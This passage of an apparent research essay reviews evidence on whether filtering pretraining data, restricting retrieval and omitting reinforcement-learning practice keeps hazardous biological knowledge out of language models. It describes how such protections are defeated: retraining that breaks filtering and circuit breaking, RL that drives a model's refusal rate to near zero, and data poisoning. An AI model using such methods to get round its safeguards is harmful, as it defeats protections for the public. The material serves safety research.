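Premise 1 is that factual hazards depend on few documents and that developers can find them. The success of a simple keyword list supports this for sensitive biology. There is also some evidence that models learn most of the knowledge from a minority of the text. *Bergson* (2026) describes a tool that traces a model's performance back to its training data. In one test, its developers trained O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly about the missing subject. They then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that the tool rated most influential. Loss on the biology questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped a random 10%. But 10% of that text is 13 million tokens, so this doesn't show that the knowledge comes from a handful of passages.

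Anthropic, which has since voiced doubts about filtering, had a harder time finding the right text in its own experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared models trained with and without it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, they describe this as a one-third reduction:

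$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The model's score on the hazardous material fell by more than the margin of error (0.4 points on each score), so the filter had some effect. But the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model also knew so little of the material that the experiment couldn't have shown a large effect. Tests of science, general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss.

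Chen and colleagues built several classifiers and compared them on example documents, which they had generated with a language model because they had no real labelled ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, performed best. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check what a cheaper classifier had flagged. Filtering with the two together slightly *increased* the trained model's score on the dangerous questions, and the cheaper classifier did better alone. They suggest that the generated examples didn't resemble real web text closely enough. A developer may therefore not know whether a filter works until they have trained a model on the filtered text, which is slow and expensive.

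Filtering has also failed in at least one larger model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. The reason is unclear because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered or how much effort they put into filtering. The filter may have been poor, or a capable model may be able to do without the missing text.

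### What else the model loses

For premise 2, the direct cost of filtering is small. Several teams found that it did no harm to distant subjects such as law or literature, but it can harm neighbouring ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27. It raised the loss on biology, a subject they wanted to keep, by 0.44, about a third as much. Chen and colleagues likewise found that filtering too aggressively harmed chemistry and biology first.

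How much this drawback matters depends on which field the hazard is in. A developer of a general assistant might not mind if it becomes slightly worse at virology, but a company that sells a model to biologists would.

Filtering can also interfere with refusal if a model has to recognise a dangerous subject to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think these models succeeded because they only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This gives developers who want both filtering and refusal training a practical reason to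 filter tokens rather than whole documents.

### Do larger models make filtering easier or harder?

Larger models learn more from each document, so Shilov and colleagues worry that such models might learn a hazardous subject from the few documents that a filter misses. They cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data. That research found that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly the same as models grew.

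If the same is true of ordinary hazardous text, a filter that works on a small corpus can fail on a larger one, even if it misses the same share of documents. Suppose a model needs 1,000 documents to learn a subject, and the filter misses 2% of the documents on that subject. If the corpus contains 10,000 of them, 200 get through, which isn't enough. In a corpus ten times as large, 2,000 get through, and the model learns the subject. The analogy with poisoning may overstate the danger, though, because attackers design their documents to influence the model, and a stray research paper rarely has as much effect.

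The experiments so far seem to show the opposite. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from both document and token filtering grew with model size, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering also tended to affect larger protein models more.

But a growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. It compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that had the same compute, and both may be improving. Rathi and Radford describe their result as a difference in the rate of improvement, which a simple formula can represent. Suppose that medical loss falls with compute as $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and as $bC^{-\beta}$ with it, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute of the matching unfiltered model, and from that the slowdown:

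$$C_0 = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha}, \qquad S = \frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The slowdown and the compute of the unfiltered model that the filtered model matches both grow with $C$. If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, for instance, a developer who spends 100 times more compute on a filtered model gets a slowdown ten times larger. But the filtered model now matches an unfiltered model trained with ten times more compute than before, so it has become considerably better at medicine.

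How useful a model is for a dangerous task depends on the knowledge it has, not on the gap between it and an unfiltered version. On this reading, filtering delays the point at which models reach a dangerous level of knowledge. The delay could be long and might be well worth having, but we can't conclude from the trend in slowdown that a large filtered model stays below that level.

Rathi and Radford warn that filtering may work better with scale for a while and then worse, because sufficiently capable models might start to learn the subject from the few examples that slip through. Better labels or a stricter threshold would help. In models of up to 521 million weights, they found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, but that a poor classifier could still work if it removed far more text than necessary. Larger models could then learn the harmless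 subjects from what remained, although the stricter threshold reduced every model's general performance.

Larger filtered models are not clearly harder to retrain either. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up, while the largest, which was nine times bigger, needed 0.10 million. With token filtering, the smallest model needed 0.16 million and the largest 0.23 million. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less retraining than the smaller ones as a share of the original training compute, whichever filter they used.

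Nobody appears to have published a larger version of O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. They stopped training their models early and never taught them to follow instructions, so the models were weak even for their size. The language-model experiments of 2026 either reused those models or trained smaller ones. A stronger model might work out some of the facts filtered out of its training text.

The stand-ins are also easier to filter than many real hazards would be, because medicine and biology are large subjects. Biology makes up about 4% of the Wikipedia text used by Shilov and colleagues, who note that this is probably higher than the share of truly dangerous material in ordinary training data. A classifier has many examples to learn from when the subject is large, and a mistake on any one document hardly matters. With a rare subject, a few missed documents could be most of the relevant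 text. None of these experiments measured uplift, so it is unknown how far a filtered model's lower test scores would translate into less help for a person attempting something dangerous.

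## Whether a filtered model can get the missing facts back

Premise 3 is that a model can't get the filtered facts any other way. Experiments clearly show that it can get them through retrieval, but the claim that it can infer them from the science it still knows is mostly conjecture.

### Giving the model the passage

To test retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

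The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still read a paragraph of biology and pick out the answer, even though filtering had removed facts from their training. Circuit breaking made models less likely to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt, presumably because the technique affects hazardous text wherever it comes from. Combining the two methods protects against a model recalling hazardous facts and against it using facts supplied in the prompt, but only while nobody alters the model. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models and supplied the passages, every combination of defences failed.

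The test probably makes retrieval look easier than it is. The researchers always supplied the right abstract, and they had asked for questions that were trivial to answer with it. In practice, a model has to know what to search for, choose between sources that disagree, and combine facts from several of them. A model that knows little about a subject may search for the wrong things. But the tested models were small and had not been trained to use tools, and current models are much better at searching.

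### Does the model add anything to the search engine?

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find something with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably offers limited extra help. This argument is convincing for a single fact on one page, but less so for a long project, where a model might also plan the work, explain unfamiliar papers and notice mistakes.

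A trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives some evidence on whether a filtered model can get the missing facts back. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

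So the model helped participants more than internet access alone did. The groups were small, though, and every participant made critical errors. The trial also can't separate what Opus 4 learned in training from what it looked up, because participants could use its research tools. A filtered model with the same tools might have helped less, but it would have kept whatever part of the advantage came from planning and explanation.

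A model can sometimes use retrieval in place of skill. Anthropic gave its models computational biology tasks meant to require long analysis, and found that they could score very high on some of them by searching the literature or remembering the answer. A developer who classed those tasks as skill-bound would have been partly wrong.

### Working out the facts

A model may be able to rederive what a filter removed, because people invented every existing dangerous technology without having read about it first. They started from related science, and a narrow filter leaves most of that science in the training text. A model that knows the same science and reasons as well as they did should be able to reach the same results.

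*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives a general version of this claim, that a sufficiently capable model with enough data, mathematics and computing power should in principle be able to reconstruct scientists' hypotheses. The paper then questions whether this is true of every discovery. Max Planck explained the radiation from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. He couldn't have deduced that assumption from classical physics, which had no place for it.

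Many dangerous facts are details that somebody had to measure, such as which of several plausible methods works and under what conditions. The need for a leap like Planck's is probably not what protects most of them. Even a chemist who knows all the relevant theory usually has to measure the melting point of a new compound. The people who made the original discoveries had laboratories as well as textbooks, so a model with only the textbooks isn't in the same position. It may be able to reason its way to a shortlist, but somebody would still have to test the options.

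*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the problem through statistics. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, which infers how much a sample has missed from how many things appear in it exactly once:

$$\text{missing share} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of factual statements in the training text, counting repeats, and $N_1$ is the number of facts that appear in it only once. If a text contains 1,000 factual statements and 200 of them are never repeated, the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being new.

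Discoveries have to come from this missing share. The paper places them on a small frontier of conjectures, with a far larger number of falsehoods beyond it, and argues that the frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The estimate fits a filtered model poorly because it assumes that facts are missing by chance, whereas a filter removes them by subject. But it is still hard to tell a discovery from a hallucination when the model has been filtered.

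Anthropic ran into this difficulty with a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic treats the average as the more realistic measure because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct.

Filtering gives more protection when guesses are harder to check. Suppose five facts are missing and the model narrows each one to four candidates. A user who can check each fact separately needs at most 20 checks, but one who can only test the finished product may have to try up to $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Inference is therefore a bigger threat in software, where checks are quick, than in a laboratory.

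### Experiments on inference

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing whether a model can rederive facts that were filtered out of its training text. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on facts about invented chatbots and found that it could then infer which chatbot had produced some example responses. It couldn't do this for every behaviour they tried, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

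This suggests that a capable model can connect facts it learned at different times, even if the prompt doesn't put them together. That could matter when a filter is leaky, because a model might assemble a dangerous fact from scattered remnants. But GPT-4o had been trained on all the facts it needed, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can supply a missing one.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a reason to be suspicious of apparent insight. It tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights on five episodes, three from the history of science and two constructed ones. In each case the model had to pick which of two candidate explanations reinterpreted the evidence, so guessing would score 50%.

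| Version of the task | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Real names | 87% |
| Names disguised, statistics kept | 48% |
| Names disguised, statistics removed | 53% |

The model seems to have been recalling the history rather than judging the explanations. It still chose correctly every time in the episode about relativity, whose central formula is recognisable even with its symbols renamed. The test is small and the model is far weaker than the best current ones, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what models can infer. But it does show that a model that correctly explains a famous discovery may not be able to make a similar one.

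The cleanest way to withhold a discovery would be to train a model only on text written before anyone made it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text up to 1913. Its developers tested it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models generally showed no knowledge of events after their cutoff dates. When a model did answer correctly about a later event, the developers suspected that modern text had leaked into the training data.

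When a filtered model is tested on whether it can work out missing facts, a correct answer could come from inference or from a document that the filter missed. Though an attacker could use the answer either way, a developer needs to know its source, because a better filter can remove the missed document but can't stop the model from reasoning.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would use unlearning to remove a result and all the knowledge that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result again from its remaining axioms and tools. The paper doesn't report any experimental results. Filtering would give a cleaner test, since unlearning is often reversible.

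Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model worked out facts that developers had deliberately filtered from its training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, so there was no sign that larger models filled in what was missing. But the largest of those models had 1.8 billion weights, probably too few to reason well about science. Much stronger models could plausibly work out the missing facts, though the support for this is so far only theoretical.

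### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company thought filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged the appeal of a model that would know too little to be dangerous even if someone stole it.

However, Anthropic found that filtering only the information directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on the model's abilities. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved it, but that this would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the model much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of data, but this didn't provide enough assurance. The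 company preferred to rely on classifiers.

Wei gave no figures. The small effect of narrow filtering would be explained if models infer the missing facts, but also if the filter missed many documents or the tests let the model search. The only figures Anthropic has published come from Chen and colleagues, who viewed filtering more favourably. They left to future work how much a model could recover from material in its prompt.

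One participant in an online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons material out of Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's description of that data is too general to confirm this. It mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates, but not weapons.

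Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, while two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18. This small drop isn't evidence that a filter had an effect, because Anthropic considers the test unreliable, since people graded it by hand, and Anthropic gave models search tools in its tests of knowledge. To measure the effect of any filter, Anthropic would have needed an otherwise identical model trained without it.

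### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, answered Wei in 2026, speaking only for himself. He welcomed the account but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, and whether it had used a simple word list or several stages. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these exact experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

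These questions are reasonable because the quality of the filter could explain the whole result. O'Brien agreed that crude filtering would struggle to remove a subject precisely. But his team's filter hadn't noticeably harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, and he thought it too early to say how precise filtering could become.

Other companies also withhold the details of their filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons material to filter the training data for its open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that no company reporting such filtering had described its methods.

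Wei's account and O'Brien's results may both be correct, because they concern different goals. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to stop a small model from recalling facts, while Anthropic wanted to stop a much stronger model, with tools, from giving a novice significant help. Filtering could achieve the first goal and contribute little to the second.

Another participant in the discussion made the stronger objection that even a perfect filter would leave a model able to find dangerous facts by searching. A company that wants to prevent this needs to monitor the model or train it not to search for them, and if those measures work, it doesn't need the filter. This is a good argument against relying on filtering alone, but a weaker one against filtering at all, since monitoring sometimes fails. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models.

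### Keeping the science for people who need it

Wei wasn't sure that broad filtering would reduce risk enough to outweigh the lost benefits to the life sciences. O'Brien thinks developers can avoid much of the loss. His team replaced the documents they had removed with more general biology, which made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. But they measured that knowledge with school and college exam questions, so a model could keep all of it and still be worse at the specialised virology that a vaccine researcher needs.

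O'Brien's proposal is to make two models from one filtered base:

1. The developer filters both pretraining and midtraining, then makes a copy of the resulting model.
2. One copy goes through the usual later training and becomes the general model. O'Brien expects it to serve more than 99% of users, and guesses that it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD.
3. The other copy trains further on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and then goes through the same later training. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, can use it.

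A developer could probably afford the extra training. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from pretraining would total about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length, and training on all of them would cost less than a tenth as much as the original run. The longest attack the researchers tried used less than a hundredth as much text as the removed documents contain.

Registration also has drawbacks. A student or a researcher at a little-known institution may have trouble proving that they need access. The company also has to protect the specialist model's weights, since a thief would get everything the filter kept out of the other model. The arrangement works only for a closed service.

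O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler version that uses retrieval. A company could keep sensitive material in a database and let its filtered model search it only when serving trusted users. The company wouldn't need a second model and could withdraw someone's access immediately. But the restriction would achieve little if the model could find the same material on the open web when serving other users.

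Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another option, a method called GRAM that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM resembles the deletable weights of Shilov and colleagues, but it has a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. Anthropic argues that training separate filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model would be too expensive, though O'Brien's proposal avoids most of that expense because his two versions share their early training.

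One experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. The developer can switch each subject's group of weights on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the training text.

These results are preliminary. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models. Since a model with a group deleted behaves much like a filtered one, retrieval would presumably get around this method too. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, a concern similar to Wei's about broad filters.

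### When a fact is out of reach

A fact is out of a model's reach only if it is absent from the weights, absent from every source the model can consult, and too hard to infer. Let $w$ be the chance that the model remembers the fact, $r$ the chance that it finds it in a source, and $i$ the chance that it works it out. If these are independent, the chance that the model has the fact, which the earlier model of facts and steps called $a$, is

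$$a = 1 - (1-w)(1-r)(1-i)$$

The values below are invented, but they show how little filtering achieves if one of the other routes stays open.

| Case | $w$ | $r$ | $i$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no search | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 | 96% |
| Filtered, no search | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Filtered, restricted search | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 35% |
| Filtered, open search | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 92% |
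| Filtered, no search, much better at inference | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 64% |

Filtering lowers only $w$. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, so most of the facts a filter removes were on public pages when the developer collected them. Many will still be there when a user asks the model to search. The exceptions include facts from pages that have since disappeared, from private data the developer had licensed, and from sources so obscure that nobody would think to look for them.

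Premise 3 is therefore false for most public facts when the model can search the open web. A company running a closed service can restrict what its model searches, which makes the premise more plausible, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because users can connect it to any search tool. Filtering gives the most lasting protection when the missing facts are hard to find, originally came from experiment rather than theory, and are hard for a user to check.

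## What reinforcement learning adds to a skill

Premise 4 is that procedural hazards come more from practice than from text. If so, a model that never practises a dangerous task should be much worse at it than one that does. Researchers agree that reinforcement learning raises scores but disagree about why. It may give a model new abilities, or it may only make the model use existing ones more reliably. In the second case, leaving out the practice reduces the hazard much less.

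### When practice can't start

In the training system described in *DAPO* (2025), as with Olmo 3, a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt in a group scores the same. The system replaces such tasks with new ones until it has a full batch of tasks that each have mixed results.

On a hard task, the likely problem is that every attempt fails. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success is

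$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of 64 attempts, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.006% |

With $p = 0.001$, about one group in 16 gives the model something to learn from. Each success raises $p$ a little, so progress speeds up once it begins. With $p$ at one in a million, only about one group in 15,600 is useful, and training may well end before the first one appears.

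Missing facts can make $p$ this small. In the earlier example, the model lacks five facts, and each has four candidates. If the model performs every step perfectly but has to guess the facts, $p$ is $1/4^5$, or about 0.001. With sixteen candidates for each, $p$ is $1/16^5$, or about one in a million. Filtering can therefore prevent a model from learning a skill through practice, even if nobody restricts the practice.

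Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a fact that the filter removed, because training makes a successful guess more likely next time. This is easiest where a program can check each guess separately. It won't happen if the model is confidently wrong, because all 64 attempts will then contain the same mistake.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested how reinforcement learning affects a model that lacks an operation the task requires. The task used two operations on five-digit strings: one moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Three small language models that had learned only the operation that moves a digit solved no problems before or after reinforcement learning.

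Knowing both operations wasn't always enough. Three models that had learned them separately solved none of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the three still solved none, while the third succeeded on 48% of its attempts. Qu later found in the records that this third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before this training began. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

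A small leak in the training data can also supply the missing operation. Qu showed the models that knew only the first operation 300 worked examples of combined problems. Reinforcement learning then raised their success rates to between 17% and 40%, although they had failed almost every question about the second operation on its own. A developer who tested that operation separately would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't use it.

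Changing the reward may not help a model that never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a puzzle about finding paths through a network. Methods that reward partial progress, encourage variety or assign credit more precisely all failed if the model never produced a correct answer. When they added easier puzzles, the model eventually solved the original ones. So a developer who leaves out only the most dangerous tasks may still prepare the model to learn them later by training it on the easier tasks that lead up to them. Developers often want to keep those easier tasks because they are useful.

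### The case that practice only sharpens

Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem, the expected pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as before with $k$ in place of $G$.

An invented example shows why $k$ matters. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on a test each time it tries. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is over 99%. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so both figures are 60%. Training has made the model far more useful, even though it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

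Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, pass@1 on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

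With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues took 25 of the hardest questions the base model had solved in one set and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the questions. Guessing is even less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

A model distilled from a stronger one beat its base model at every value of $k$, so distillation seems to have added abilities that reinforcement learning didn't.

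If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, a model that has never practised them can still perform them occasionally. Someone who can check the results automatically could keep trying until an attempt succeeds, without training the model. Leaving the practice out of training would make the model less reliable, which gives some protection when a failed attempt has serious consequences for that person or is likely to be noticed.

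These results come from fairly small models and from subjects well represented in pretraining text. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the results. They also suggest that models may need repeated interaction with an environment, which their experiments didn't include, to discover anything new.

### The case that practice builds new skills

A month later, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argued that longer reinforcement learning does make a difference. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* claims that it can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. But nobody knows exactly what text such a base model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new or one the base model already had but very rarely showed.

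Experiments with artificial tasks avoid this problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model what individual functions do to strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to apply combinations it hadn't seen, including longer chains than any it had practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. Neither did reinforcement learning on the individual functions, according to their blog post about the work. Yuan and colleagues think pass@k studies found no new skills because those studies used tasks the base models could already do well.

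They found that a model that had practised combining functions in one task could also combine them in a different task, provided it already knew the second task's basic operations. If this happens with real skills, leaving out every exercise that chains steps into an attack might not be enough, because the model could still learn to chain them from ordinary programming projects.

Other researchers have found less flexibility. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that practised on chains of three to five mathematical sub-problems improved only if they had already seen worked examples with two, even when they could solve each sub-problem separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on mathematical skills they had practised individually, but mostly failed on problems that needed two of those skills together.

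All of these experiments suggest that models learn a whole task poorly by practising its parts separately. This favours task selection, because a developer might keep the useful parts of a dangerous procedure and leave out the exercises that combine them. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that whole tasks are also good practice for their parts, so a model trained without the dangerous exercises may end up slightly worse at the useful skills they contain.

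### How much the model has to know first

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial arithmetic story problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations each.

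For problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues also found. For longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, but only if the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. The best practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, and the base model solved them occasionally.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting for the stories, such as a school instead of a zoo, and included only the simplest problems in that setting. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve harder problems there, even ones with 20 operations, when the simple problems made up 1% of the text, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%.

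The failure at 0.1% is encouraging for filtering, because it means a filter can block later practice without being perfect. The success at 1% is less encouraging, because very simple examples were enough. The threshold probably doesn't apply to large models, since real hazardous text is usually a far smaller share of the corpus even before filtering, and a large model has much more related knowledge to use.

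Abdulsalam and colleagues also controlled all of their model's training text. They pretrained it on rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. Writing out every step of the hardest problems would have exceeded the length limit on answers, so the model had to find shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

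A language model with 4 billion weights did something similar with logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, it learned to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. It also used a kind of shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that the practice problems had never required, and it did so correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

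This is good evidence that practice can build procedures from simpler steps. But the problems were hard largely because of the length limit. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others by the long route if allowed longer answers. An attacker can usually allow longer answers, in which case the practice would have added speed and convenience rather than a wholly new ability.

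*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward alone doesn't create abilities. Reward can help create them when practice also includes search, interaction or new information, because these let a model reach behaviour it wouldn't otherwise have produced. Most of the experiments above used self-contained puzzles. A model that practises on real software can run a program, read the error message and try something else, so results on puzzles may understate how much it would learn.

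### What leaving the practice out would achieve

Qu proposes measuring, before training starts, how often the model solves the whole task and how well it performs each part when told which part to do. The first two columns below follow Qu's scheme, and the third gives the likely consequence for a dangerous skill.

| Before practice | Effect of practice | Effect of leaving practice out |
|---|---|---|
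| The model sometimes solves the whole task | It succeeds much more reliably | The ability stays latent, and repeated attempts or a little training bring it out |
| It can do the parts but almost never the whole | It may learn the whole task if it ever succeeds | It lacks the combination, and an outsider has to provide examples or easier tasks first |
| It can't do one of the parts | Almost none | Almost none, because the missing part already prevents success |

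Premise 4 is most useful in the second case, where practice contributes something that the text didn't, but even there the protection may be weak. One of Qu's models knew both string operations but never solved a problem that combined them. After 100 worked examples and 150 rounds of reinforcement learning, it solved 45% of these problems. So a model that has all the parts can need little training to combine them. A real attack is far more complicated than rearranging digits, though, so we can't use this result to estimate how much training an attacker would need.

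A hazard can also move from one row to another. As base models improve, they will solve more of the dangerous tasks some of the time without any practice, so leaving that practice out of reinforcement learning will do less to reduce the hazard.

### Penalising a solution instead of leaving out the task

A developer who keeps a dual-use task and gives hazardous solutions a low score may only make the model less willing to produce them.

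Let $q$ be the chance that the model attempts the hazardous solution when a user asks for it, and $c$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. The user then gets the solution with probability $q \times c$. If $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, that is 72%. Training can reduce this to 0.8% by lowering $q$ to 0.01 without changing $c$.

There is a good reason to expect this. Abdulsalam and colleagues analysed how group comparisons affect any feature of an answer, such as a particular phrase or step. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ attempts score well, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of those and $k^-$ of the others. With rewards of 1 and 0, training pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

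$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If refusals score well and hazardous solutions score badly, the opening words of a refusal appear in all of the high-scoring responses and none of the low-scoring ones. The difference between these two proportions is 1, the largest possible, so training strongly favours refusing. Training also discourages the steps of the hazardous solution, but mainly in response to hazardous requests. Many of the same steps, such as reading code or running a test, earn rewards on ordinary programming tasks, so training continues to reinforce them there.

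The penalty also loses its effect as it succeeds. Once $q$ falls to 0.0001, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains even one successful hazardous solution is about 0.5%. Nearly every group then consists entirely of refusals. The model learns nothing further from such groups, so whatever remains of $c$ will probably persist.

Rewards can also strengthen a skill. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring each step of the reasoning, as well as the final answer, raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 percentage points on problems longer than those the model had practised. A developer who keeps a security task could reward the model for finding and repairing a flaw, but not for progress towards exploiting it. That might limit the model's skill at exploiting flaws more than a penalty would, though a model that can repair a flaw understands a good deal about it.

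*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that refusal leaves ability intact. The researchers, working at OpenAI, studied the larger version of gpt-oss, which the company had trained to refuse unsafe requests. They gave the model further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying, and its refusal rate fell close to 0%. With light tuning of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

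The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it further, it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. That training included biology practice and web browsing, so the model's new willingness to answer explains only part of the improvement.

Teaching a model to refuse is also slightly different from penalising particular solutions while it trains on a task. A better experiment would penalise one model for hazardous solutions to a set of tasks, withhold those tasks from another, and measure how much retraining each needs to acquire the skill. No published study seems to have made that comparison.

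### OpenAI's worst-case test

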